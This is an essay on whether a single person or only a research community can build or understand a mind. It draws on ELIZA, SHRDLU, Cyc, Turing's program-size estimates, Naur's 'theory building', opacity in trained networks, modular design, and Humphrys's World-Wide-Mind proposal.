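# Can One Person Understand a Complex Intelligent System, or Only a Research Community?

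## What it means to build a system and to understand it

Some researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science hold that only a research community could build or understand a mind, natural or artificial, because it is too large for any one person or laboratory. Others reply that a single designer can build a working system without fully understanding it, a possibility the mathematician Alan Turing acknowledged in 1950 when he wrote about machines that learn.

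The reply concerns who can build a mind, so it doesn't rebut the other half of the original claim, that a mind is too large for one person to understand. "Can one person do it?" is two questions, one about building and one about understanding. A single person might be able to do both, only build, only understand, or do neither.

One person might both build and understand the system, as a programmer does with a small program. One person might also build it without understanding it, the possibility Turing left open. Or many people might build a system that one of them understands. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, describes how Prony organised human computers during the French Revolution to calculate enormous mathematical tables. Each computer needed to understand only one step, and a master mathematician could in principle check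 the whole. Finally, one person might be able to neither build nor understand the system, which is roughly the view the computer scientist Mark Humphrys took in 2001 (not the philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity comes up below). That view leaves open whether a group can understand a system that none of its members understands.

### Hand-written systems and trained ones

Which answer looks plausible depends largely on the kind of system. In a symbolic program, people write the rules and the knowledge. One example is ELIZA, the conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) got an early version running again and described what it did in *ELIZA Reanimated*. ELIZA works from a script of keywords, each with a rank, a pattern to match against the user's sentence and a few reply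 templates. Given the sentence "your foot itches", the program found the keyword "your", swapped it for "my", and put the rest of the sentence into a template to produce "Why are you concerned over my foot itches". A person can trace that reply to the line that produced it.

A trained neural network has no such line. Its programmer specifies a structure of simple arithmetic units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a parameter. She also writes a training procedure that feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. The finished network's behaviour depends on the parameters' final values, which nobody chose.

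There are also two kinds of builders, teams and research communities. A team works under one person, like Prony's master mathematician, who divides the task and puts the results together. A research community is many groups who build on, check and criticise one another's work, with nobody in charge of the whole. A community can carry a piece of work much further than its author did, but it can also share a mistake about that work. ELIZA had an author and, later, a community. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the contractor BBN, read Weizenbaum's 1966 article, bet that he could write something similar, and did so in a different language, Lisp, without anyone assigning him the job. His version spread over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. According to Lane and colleagues, academics then believed for some fifty years that Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in Lisp.

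### Method and mechanism

"Understanding a system" is also ambiguous. Understanding the method means knowing how somebody made the system, including its code, its training procedure and the reasons for the design choices. Understanding the mechanism means knowing how the finished system produces its behaviour. For ELIZA, the two are nearly the same, because the program runs the rules that Weizenbaum wrote. But the training code for a neural network describes how to arrive at its parameters, and a person can know that code by heart without knowing what the parameters do.

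A person's impression that she understands a mechanism is weak evidence that she does. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, point out that neither a correct answer, nor confidence, nor the sense that an explanation is clear shows understanding by itself. Three tests are harder to pass without understanding. She can be asked to explain why the system did one thing and not another by pointing to the parts responsible, to predict what it will do with an input she has not tried, and to find and remove a fault without breaking anything else. The ELIZA revivers could do all of this with the "your" rule. They replaced the template about being concerned with a new one, "worry about your own", expected it to appear only after the other templates had been used, and saw it on the fourth try.

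Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured something close to the repair test in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java code unaided and another with the help of a large language model (LLM), the kind of trained network behind chatbots. For a third task, participants only read the description. The experimenters then planted errors in the code for all three tasks and asked participants to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with the LLM, and 66.9% in code they had not seen before.

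Writing code oneself evidently helps one understand it, though the tasks were tiny and participants only had to spot the errors, not fix them. Memory was part of the reason, as participants attributed 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code to remembering the original. Their ratings of their own understanding were less sensitive than the test. Of the 33 people whose ratings Oertel and colleagues could use, 18 said they understood both of their own pieces of code equally well.

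### Opacity, and how much detail matters

Philosophers call the opposite condition epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a cognitive agent at a given time if and only if the agent does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time, so a single unknown element is enough. Because the definition is relative to an agent and a time, the same process can be opaque to a student but transparent to her teacher, and can later become transparent to the student. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, concludes from this that opacity comes in degrees and that people can sometimes reduce it by working on the process.

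Humphreys also has a stronger notion, on which a process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are so fast and complex that "no human or group of humans" can in practice reproduce or understand them. When scientists divide up a long proof, no one person understands all of it, but someone understands each piece. Humphreys says that opacity in computing has a very different source. If he is right, and if artificial minds resemble simulations in this respect, then a research community is no better able to understand them than one person is.

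Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, questions which elements are "epistemically relevant", and I think the definition needs to be amended in response.

If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at each date, they are few enough for a scientist to know, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, so again the simulation is not opaque. Beisbart proposes to call a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise, which is close to saying that they do not understand the mechanism. Humphreys's version is still useful if one first says what the person is trying to explain, because which steps matter depends on that.

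In a passage from *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his granddaughter Natalie, a programmer, quotes on her blog, Weizenbaum writes that understanding something "always means understanding it at a certain level". An actuary uses mathematics whose foundations she has probably never studied. Everyone who makes change uses arithmetic, but hardly anyone knows its axioms. People know what goes in and what comes out, and they rely on such things as a program relies on a subroutine. Weizenbaum denied that practical life offers any ultimate understanding beyond this. He also denied that a programmer must understand something thoroughly before she can program it, since people often write programs in order to understand.

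A chess programmer may know how her program works and still not know why it made a particular move. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on Weizenbaum, makes this point about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A program of this sort looks ahead through a vast number of continuations, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score against the opponent's best replies. The programmer knows this, but when asked about one rook move, she can at first say only that it scored highest. With a log of the search and a week to study it, she might trace the few lines of play that decided the move.

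Her results on the three tests are mixed. She can explain the search in general, and if the program gives away pawns needlessly, she knows which scoring rule to check. But she cannot predict the next move without running the program or playing as well as it does. She understands the mechanism at the level of the search but not of the single move, so whether she understands it depends on which level is meant.

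A person can know every detail of how a program works and still be unable to explain why it makes a particular choice. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes a chess program that Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented in 1977 for the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had no complete set of rules for playing this endgame, so he had the machine work backwards through all four million positions and store the best move for each in a look-up table. Someone who memorised that table could predict every move the program would make, and no step of the look-up would be hidden from her, but if asked why the queen goes to a certain square, she could only cite the entry.

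Memorising everything is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) uses the example of Johannes Kepler, who compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. Someone who knows the laws understands the motions better than someone who has learned the observations by heart. On the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's more general account, summarised in *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a thinker understands a subject better when she can generate more information about it from less memorised information. As Beisbart notes, Humphreys himself accepted that leaving out details can increase understanding.

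This weakens one quick argument for the community view, that a mind has too many parts for one person to remember. It surely does, but there are also more observations of the solar system than anyone can remember. Whether one person can understand a mind depends on whether it has a description short enough for her to grasp that still lets her explain, predict and repair it.

### The theory of a program

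A short description of how a system works may omit why its makers built it that way. The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that most of a programmer's knowledge was of these reasons. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that the main product of programming is a "theory" held by the programmers, with the program text and its documentation as by-products. He takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity, in this sense, can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

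Naur says that a programmer who has the theory of her program can do three things. She can explain which activity in the world each part of the program text matches, and how the text handles each such activity. She can say why each part is what it is, with a justification that rests in the end on her own judgement. And she can respond constructively when someone demands a change, because she sees how the new demand resembles things the program already does. The theory covers the reasons behind the method as well as much of the mechanism. Naur argues that nobody could write all of it down, because the third ability depends on seeing that two demands are alike. He claims that this is like recognising a face or a tune, and that no set of rules captures it.

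Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and giving useful results for years, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone, and advises a new team to throw away the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

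His main evidence is a case in which one group wrote a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions, and another group wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer. The second group received the annotated program text and extensive written discussion of its design, and could ask the first group for advice. In several major cases, they proposed additions that would have wrecked the compiler's simple structure and ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested short solutions within the existing design. Later, other programmers took over without that advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

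Humphreys's definition covers little of this, since nobody had hidden any line of the compiler from the newcomers. They could presumably have explained and predicted what a given piece of it did. They failed at repair only in a demanding sense, in that their patches could give the right output and still leave the program worse for later programmers. On that point they were in epistemic dependence, relying on other people's knowledge that they could not check for themselves. The case is telling, but it is only one case, and Naur does not compare it with teams that coped.

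The revival of ELIZA offers a loose comparison. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written a popular imitation of ELIZA in the 1970s, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original among Weizenbaum's papers. Running it required about 2,600 lines of code, mostly uncommented, and some functions were missing. The revivers could find no documentation for one of these, LETTER, so they inferred from the code that called it that it sorted characters into 14 classes, and wrote their own version. The program ran on 21 December 2024 and went on to reproduce the conversation in Weizenbaum's 1966 article almost exactly.

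The revival seems to count against Naur's "strictly impossible". Naur could answer that the revivers had more than documentation, since one had already written a close imitation from the 1966 article and another had worked for years with SLIP, the list-processing system underneath ELIZA. He could also point out that they recovered the mechanism but had to guess at some of the reasons behind it. For example, the printout contained a complete "teaching" mode, which let users edit the rules in mid-conversation and which Weizenbaum's article mentions only in passing. Lane and colleagues can only suppose that he abandoned it because text editors had become available. ELIZA is also a small program, so its revival is weak evidence about the 200,000-line industrial system that Naur describes elsewhere in his paper.

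Programmers have resumed this debate now that language models write much of their code. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) takes the opposite position to Naur's, arguing that coding agents remember nothing between sessions, so the theory of a program must be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where people can inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) gives that role to well-written prose. But the fact that agents need a written theory does not show that anyone has managed to write one, and Naur's newcomers had plenty of written material. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) raises a different worry, that nobody may ever have held the theory behind generated code, whereas Naur described a theory that people once held and then lost.

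### Training code that one person can read in an afternoon

A trained neural network is a more extreme case of this last possibility. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. One person can read those lines in an afternoon, and students on deep-learning courses learn what they do. After training, researchers can inspect every parameter and every elementary operation. Yet Lillicrap and Kording judge that people understand the trained network far less deeply than they understand the code that trained it.

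Someone who has read the training code can justify each line of it, but she lacks the abilities Naur describes when it comes to the finished network. She cannot say what a given parameter corresponds to in the world, or why it has its value, except that training produced it. If the network confuses two breeds of dog, she has no rule to correct. She can add photographs and train again, which changes the network only indirectly, and then she has to test the new network to see whether the change worked.

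A computer can replay every multiplication in a neural network, so a 2019 editorial in *The Guardian*, quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), overstated the problem. It held that engineers can reconstruct the steps that led to an air crash or a fault in a conventional program, but that neural networks cannot "even in principle" be debugged that way. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) makes the more careful claim that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time. Even a full replay would leave the reader roughly where Thompson's table left its imaginary memoriser, with every entry but no explanation for any of them. She needs a shorter description that still passes the tests, and interpretability, the research that tries to explain what goes on inside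 trained networks, is the search for one.

The person who wrote the 100 lines has built something that works without understanding its mechanism, so real cases already support that answer to the opening question. It is less clear whether she built it alone. Her program is so short partly because it uses software libraries and learns from labelled photographs that many other people made.

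## The argument that one person cannot build or grasp a mind

For all its borrowed parts, a 100-line training program is a job that one person can finish. People who think that a mind needs a community say that no single person could finish a mind or take in the result. Humphrys, whose World-Wide-Mind proposal would assemble one mind from many laboratories' work, is among them. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

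1. A mind needs a very large amount of distinct content or mechanism.
2. One person has limited time and a limited capacity to learn.
3. Nobody can compress this content, or divide it into parts, so that one person could still grasp the whole.
4. Therefore it takes many people to build or understand a mind.

Evidence about building a mind does not necessarily apply to understanding one, since a person might have time to read something that she does not have time to write.

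### How much there is to write

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated how large a program a thinking machine would need. His standard was the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

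Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that about sixty workers could write the program if they worked steadily for fifty years and "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". At his rate, those 3,000 person-years would produce 1.1 billion digits if nobody took a day off, or 900 million if everybody worked 300 days a year. This is close to his storage estimate, as he wrote that he would be surprised if the imitation game required more than a billion binary digits, at least against a blind opponent.

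This agreement shows only that Turing's arithmetic was right, since he presumably chose sixty workers because they would fill a store of about that size. The figure of a billion was a guess. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from ten billion binary digits to a million billion. Turing favoured the lower estimates, and believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of the total. If the highest estimate were right and such thinking used one per cent of it, the job would take 600,000 workers.

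Even on Turing's figures, one person would need a million working days, or more than 3,000 years, to write the program. In a 33-year career she would write about ten million digits, a hundredth of the total.

She could read the program much faster than she could write it. Turing notes that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* holds about two billion digits, twice as many as his machine would need. At five binary digits to a letter, the encyclopaedia would be nearly 70 million words, which someone reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would finish in about a year and a half. A person can read a program without grasping it, as Thompson's chess table showed, but lack of time would not stop one person from studying everything the sixty workers wrote. Turing's estimate is therefore much stronger evidence that one person could not write a mind by hand than that one person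 could not understand one.

He also didn't think that anyone had to write it all by hand. He wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and turned to machines that learn.

### What one student wrote, and what a staff wrote

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, one of the best-known symbolic programs, for his doctorate at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A user typed English sentences about toy blocks on a table, and the program replied and moved the blocks on a screen with a simulated robot arm. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) reproduces a long conversation with it. When the user asked for a big red block, the program first moved the green one on top of it. When the user asked whether the table could pick up blocks, it answered no, because its rules allowed only animate things to pick anything up. The user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes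 and a pyramid, and SHRDLU built one. When the user kept asking why it had moved a certain block, it answered by working back through its record of goals to the user's own request.

SHRDLU took up about 100K of storage on the laboratory's PDP-10 computer. If that means 100,000 of the machine's 36-bit words, it comes to 3.6 million bits, about a third of what one programmer would write in a career at Turing's pace. Winograd built it by himself in about two years, using tools and ideas that a community had developed. He worked faster than Turing's pace partly because he wrote in LISP, a language whose software turns one line into many machine instructions. He told Vendelø (2002), in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*, that students of his generation found the machines and LISP already in place and could just take a problem and apply them. His approach to grammar also drew on the work of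 the linguist Michael Halliday, with whom he had studied in London.

Winograd had chosen the tiny world of blocks deliberately. He found it impossible to separate a person's knowledge of language from her other knowledge, and thought it "clearly folly" at that point to try to give a program all of it. For example, suppose someone says she dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke. "It" means the table if she has just asked where the toolbox is, but the bottle if she has just asked for the furniture polish. A listener has to know what people do with tools and polish to tell which she means. SHRDLU relied on rough rules, such as preferring whatever the previous sentence was about, and he admitted that they touched "only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge".

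Extending the program to ordinary conversation would have meant supplying the rest of this knowledge. The IT History Society's *Terry Allen Winograd*, a short biography, presents SHRDLU as a classic case of how hard it is for a programmer to build up such knowledge by hand and how brittle the resulting programs are. Winograd later left AI to study how people and computers interact. In his 2000 interview with Vendelø, he said that AI still lacked the basic science it needed and that combining existing mechanisms would not be enough. He expected the missing science to come from biology. If he was right, even sixty programmers would not have helped much, because they could write down only what somebody already knew.

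Douglas Lenat, by contrast, relied on quantity. In 1984 he left a professorship at Stanford to start Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical statements that a computer could draw conclusions from. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives examples: an apple falls if you let go of it, an apple is not bigger than a person, and a person cannot throw an apple into space. Encyclopedias leave such things out because their readers already know them.

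In 1986, Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that 100 person-years had gone into the project and that his staff had written about a million axioms by hand, covering some 100,000 concepts. That is roughly forty axioms per person per working day. They already had four times his original minimum number of rules, but were nowhere near done. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars.

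Cyc came surprisingly close to Turing's estimate. It took 2,000 person-years of work, two-thirds of the 3,000 he predicted. Its size is harder to compare, but if each of its 30 million statements links three out of 100,000 concepts, each takes about fifty binary digits to record. Together they would take 1.5 billion, somewhat more than Turing allowed. Yet Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence.

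Lenat also planned to write only part of the knowledge by hand. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a post that quotes Liu's essay, he predicted that once people had entered enough common sense, the system would start learning by reading texts and running its own experiments. He repeatedly announced that this breakthrough was close, but it never came.

Most outside assessments of Cyc are harsh. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calling it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". That same month, Lenat, who considered Cyc mostly complete, told MIT Technology Review about "the doneness of Cyc", and a company called Lucid was bringing it to market. Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic AI, is kinder in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*. He credits Lenat as the first person to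 try really hard to make symbolic AI work, but acknowledges that many who know of Cyc dismiss it.

Cyc took 2,000 person-years, or fifty careers of forty years each, which is good evidence that one person cannot write out common sense by hand. It doesn't show that fifty careers are enough. It also provides little evidence about research communities, because Lenat's staff were a team under one director. Liu thinks the secrecy and insularity of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse. A proponent of research communities can fairly say that outsiders never built on Cyc and criticised it on the scale that such a community would.

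Nearly every adult already has common sense, so it seems odd to treat Cyc's content as too much for one person. Lenat's staff already knew that apples fall, but they had to notice that they knew it, decide how to state it and check it against everything else in the system. For this kind of content, limited time restricts how much one person can write down rather than how much they can know.

### How much one person can learn

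Technical knowledge is different, because people have to learn it before they can use it. The economist Benjamin Jones studied how this affects inventors in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Each generation inherits more knowledge than the last, so a newcomer has more to learn before she can add anything. She can study for longer or learn a narrower field, but with a narrower field she will more often need partners who know the neighbouring ones.

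Jones studied United States patents from 1975 to 1999 and matched many of the inventors to their dates of birth. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The chance that an inventor's next patent would be in a different field, which Jones used to measure specialisation, fell by about 6% per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose by about 17% per decade.

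Easier communication or a greater readiness to share credit could also have enlarged the teams, but Jones's comparison between fields makes these less likely to be the full explanation. He measured how much earlier work a field rests on by tracing its patents' citations back to older patents, and then the citations in those. In fields that rest on more earlier work, inventors were more specialised and teams were larger, whereas easier communication should have affected all fields about equally. Age at first patent did not differ much between fields. Jones's model predicts this too, because people entering a demanding field can narrow their speciality instead of studying for longer.

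The study supports the premise that one person's capacity to learn is limited, and shows that inventors have been adjusting to it. But the changes are modest, and the two or three inventors named on a patent are far fewer than a research community. Author lists on AI papers have also grown, though that alone does not show that the work needed so many people.

Accumulated knowledge can also reduce how much a newcomer has to learn. Winograd did not have to learn how to build a PDP-10 or design LISP before writing SHRDLU. Earlier researchers had built their knowledge into tools he could rely on, as Weizenbaum's actuary relies on mathematics. How much one person must know to build or understand a mind therefore depends on how much of the underlying detail she can safely ignore.

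### Dividing a system so that one person can follow it

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, defined a complex system as a large number of parts that interact in a non-simple way, so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction will find it "not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole" (quoted in Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, 2025). Simon did not conclude that such systems are beyond us. He thought that most of the complex systems we meet are near-decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts.

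He gives the example of a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room soon settles to a single temperature, while differences between rooms take much longer to disappear. In the short run, the rooms are almost independent of each other. In the long run, a room affects its neighbours only through its overall temperature. One thermometer per room is then enough to predict how the building will behave. A person who knows the room temperatures understands the building at that level, and she can look into the cubicles of any one room when she needs to.

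Simon also argued that stable parts make a complex thing much quicker to build. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have a thousand pieces each. Whenever Tempus stops to answer the telephone, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds units of ten pieces that hold together by themselves, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption undoes very little of his work. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each piece, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch, though an exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000. Stable parts therefore affect what one person can build, since someone who works alone for years has to be able to stop and resume without losing much progress.

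A programmer can create such parts deliberately, and David Parnas gave a rule for doing so in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He compared two ways of dividing up a small indexing program, which takes a list of titles, rotates each title so that every word in it comes first once, and sorts the results alphabetically. The obvious way is to make one module, or separately written part, for each step: reading the titles, shifting the words, sorting, and printing. All of these modules then depend on how the computer stores the titles, so a programmer who changes the storage has to change every module.

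Parnas instead gave each module a design decision that might change and hid it from the other modules. Only one module contains the code for storing the titles, and the others call it to get a given word of a given title. A programmer can change the storage by rewriting that one module. She can also study the program one module at a time, because to use a module she needs to know only what it does for the others. This principle, information hiding, is the best reply to the premise that no division would let one person grasp the whole. She does not need to keep every detail in mind at once if she knows how the modules fit together and can look inside any of them.

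Cyc's builders divided their work too. They sorted its millions of statements into "microtheories", each of which had to be internally consistent but could conflict with the others. For example, a microtheory about a novel can include the statement that vampires exist, even if another microtheory contradicts it.

### Whether a mind has parts of this kind

Parnas's program was small and he knew exactly what it was for, but a mind may not divide into parts as neatly. Winograd denied that anyone could understand language by understanding syntax, meaning and use separately, because language works through their interaction. He built SHRDLU so that these parts interacted. When a user typed "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the grammar program first tried "the blue pyramid on the block" as the name of one object. It immediately called a program that dealt with meaning, which searched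 the list of objects and found no such pyramid. The grammar program needed that fact to settle the sentence's structure, and it then took "on the block in the box" as the place where the pyramid should go.

Language can still be divided into parts in this example. SHRDLU had a grammar, routines for meaning and a system for drawing conclusions, and Winograd could describe how each called on the others. Simon's near-decomposable systems also allow some interaction between parts. But the more the parts of a program depend on one another, the less a person can ignore while working on one, and the harder each part is for someone else to reuse. *The problem with SHRDLU*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, criticizes the program because it mixed language processing with planning and because it was hard to draw general lessons from it.

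Researchers may also disagree about how to divide a system into components. In the early 1970s, two groups working on computer speech understanding divided the task very differently. At BBN, William Woods's group assigned sounds, words, grammar, meaning and topic to separate components, and planned another component to control when each one ran. To find out what information the components needed to exchange, the researchers acted as the components and sent each other messages through a computer. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University had no such controller. Its components worked independently and shared their guesses about the sentence on a common scratchpad. This made it easy to add a component, but it was unclear whether the components would cooperate well enough. For both groups, finding the right way to divide speech understanding was part of the research.

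The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that some of the mind divides well into separate parts, while the rest hardly divides at all. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception relies on fairly isolated modules. An optical illusion, for instance, persists even when the viewer knows it is one. But when people decide what to believe, anything they know might be relevant. A fact about plants could in principle bear on a question about the stars. Fodor therefore expected cognitive science to make little progress in explaining how people decide what to believe.

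If Fodor is right, the premise that a mind cannot be divided up to help one person understand it is at least partly true. But this also makes it harder to conclude that a community could do better. Laboratories can share the work only if each can do something useful without knowing everything the others know, and they would have no sensible way to do this if every part of a mind depended strongly on every other part. Simon also noticed this difficulty, and suggested that we might be largely unable to observe or understand complex systems that lack a hierarchy of parts.

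The community argument therefore holds only if a mind divides well enough for separate groups to work on it, but has so many parts, or such complicated connections between them, that no single person can follow even an outline of the whole. This is possible, but it doesn't follow from a mind having a great deal of content or from its parts interacting.

### Why more people may not help

Even if a mind is too large for one person to build, many people might not be able to build a good one either. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360, explained why adding people can fail. If each of *n* people has to coordinate with each of the others, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 communication channels. Five people have 10 channels, and fifty have 1,225.

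A good division of the work greatly reduces this number. If the fifty people form ten teams of five, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, there are ten channels inside each team and 45 between the leaders, or 145 in all. But this works only if the teams' parts have few connections to each other. If a change in one part can upset any of the others, people who never talk to each other will break each other's work, as Naur's second group would have broken the compiler.

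Brooks also thought that the most important quality of a system's design was conceptual integrity, meaning that the whole follows one consistent set of ideas. He thought a design could have it only if it came from one mind, or from a very few minds in agreement. He learned this on OS/360. The manager in charge of its architecture had ten good people and wanted ten months to write the specifications, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 people who would otherwise be idle, and promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late anyway, the result was worse, and he estimated that its lack of conceptual integrity added a year to the debugging.

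Brooks wanted one person or a small group to decide what the system should do and how it should appear to its users, while many others worked out how to make it do so. The architect needs to grasp the design but not every line of code. This is a problem for the argument that a mind needs many people because it is too large for one to grasp. If the outline of a mind is small enough for one person to grasp, then one person can understand the whole at that level. If it is too large, then by Brooks's standard no one can give the mind a coherent design, and a larger staff will only make it less coherent.

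A defender of communities might reply that Brooks was talking about products with a specification and a deadline, and science has neither. Researchers propose incompatible ideas, test them and drop most of them, and what survives can be coherent without an architect, as in physics. This is a reasonable reply about understanding a mind, but it is less convincing about building one, because somebody has to make the surviving parts run together as one system. Having an architect does not guarantee success either, since Cyc fell short even though Lenat led it for almost forty years.

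For symbolic programs, the first two premises are sound. SHRDLU shows how much one person can do in a very small world, and Cyc shows how quickly the work exceeds a single career when the world is larger. People have to write every rule, or at least everything from which the program derives its rules, so their time limits what the program can do. The third premise is much weaker here, because the programmers choose the parts and can choose ones that a single person can follow.

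How much one person can build depends on the method. When Winograd was a student, researchers argued over whether a computer needed full logical understanding to recognise speech. By 2000, as he told Vendelø, dictation programs were up to 90% accurate without it, using statistics and a great deal of computing power. Such a system may contain as much as Turing's sixty workers could have written, or more, but its builder does not have to write it. Someone trying to understand it still has limited time, and if nobody chose its parts, she may not find any that she can study separately.

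## A proposal to assemble one mind from many laboratories' work

If many laboratories each build part of a mind, somebody still has to make the parts run together. In *The World-Wide-Mind* (2001), Mark Humphrys of Dublin City University argued that AI may be too big for any single laboratory, and proposed that researchers put the parts of minds on the internet as running programs. Anyone could then combine them without asking the people who wrote them or knowing how the parts worked.

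He accepted that perhaps nobody would understand the result. He expected minds to become as complex as a national economy, in which somebody may understand each component but nobody can understand how the whole behaves. *Constructing complex minds through multiple authors* (Humphrys and O'Leary, 2002) adds the example of London, which no single person or company built.

Cities and economies show that people can jointly build something that none of them understands, but they don't show that a mind is this sort of thing. Someone building a mind for a single body also has to make it settle on one action at a time, whereas millions of Londoners can do different things at once. Humphrys knew this and rejected the idea that a mind would emerge once enough people were communicating. He said that somebody has to construct it deliberately.

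### What he thought was wrong with other approaches

Most AI researchers worked on one piece of the mind, such as vision or language, and assumed that other modules would one day supply the rest. In the meantime, people filled in for the missing modules by giving the program its input and interpreting its output. Humphrys (2001), in *Distributing a Mind on the Internet*, objected that nobody ever built the whole mind, so nobody had to work out how a creature with several goals settles the conflicts between them. Humphrys also pointed out that a specialist can dismiss a hard problem as somebody else's.

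Researchers on "animats", or artificial animals, started instead with a simple but complete creature and tried to work up to more complex ones. Humphrys credited them with good work on conflicts between goals, but thought their creatures would eventually become too complex for one laboratory. He suspected Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, was already reaching that point. A third group held that minds are too hard to design and that researchers should evolve them, by having a computer vary many control programs and keep the best. Humphrys replied that evolved programs were not noticeably more advanced than designed or trained ones, and that this group, too, seemed to assume one laboratory could do everything.

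Decades of history supported his complaint about specialists. His argument against the animat builders and the evolutionists mostly repeats his starting claim that a complex enough creature will be too much for one laboratory, and a suspicion about Cog is weak evidence for that claim.

### Why he let the parts overlap

Humphrys thought researchers would never agree on a list of parts to divide among laboratories. The two speech groups of the 1970s, who divided the same task so differently, suggest he was right. Any agreement wouldn't last, because even if ten groups divided a mind perfectly, an outsider could add an eleventh part the next day that did some of the same things differently.

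Humphrys therefore allowed several parts to attempt the same job and looked for ways to resolve conflicts between them. He thought this wastefulness might be a mark of intelligence. Parnas also hid the inside of each module from the others, but he gave each one a definite job that a programmer could learn without looking inside. In Humphrys's scheme, the author of a part need not explain what it is for, and other parts cannot rely on that information. This makes it much easier to contribute a part, but it removes the feature of Parnas's modules that lets one person follow the whole system.

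### How the parts connect

A "world server" is a program that runs an environment, usually simulated, and a creature's body within it. On request, it returns the current state, meaning what the body senses, or carries out an action. A "mind server" receives a state and returns an action. The user runs a third program, the client, which repeatedly requests the state from the world server, passes it to the mind server, and sends the resulting action back to the world server. The mind can work by any method and stays on its author's computer, so nobody has to install it. As a first test, Humphrys suggested connecting two ELIZA-type programs so that each one's reply became the other's input.

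A mind server can also call other mind servers. Suppose somebody notices from the scores that one mind does well in the open and another does well near walls. She can write a wrapper, a short program that passes the state to one mind or the other depending on where the creature is. She needs to know which mind scores better where, but not why. Her wrapper looks like an ordinary mind server to everybody else, so another person can wrap it too. The original minds stay online unchanged.

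A wrapper works only if its author can say in advance which mind's action to use in each state. If she can't, she can use an action-selection server, which takes a list of minds, gets an action from each and chooses between the actions.

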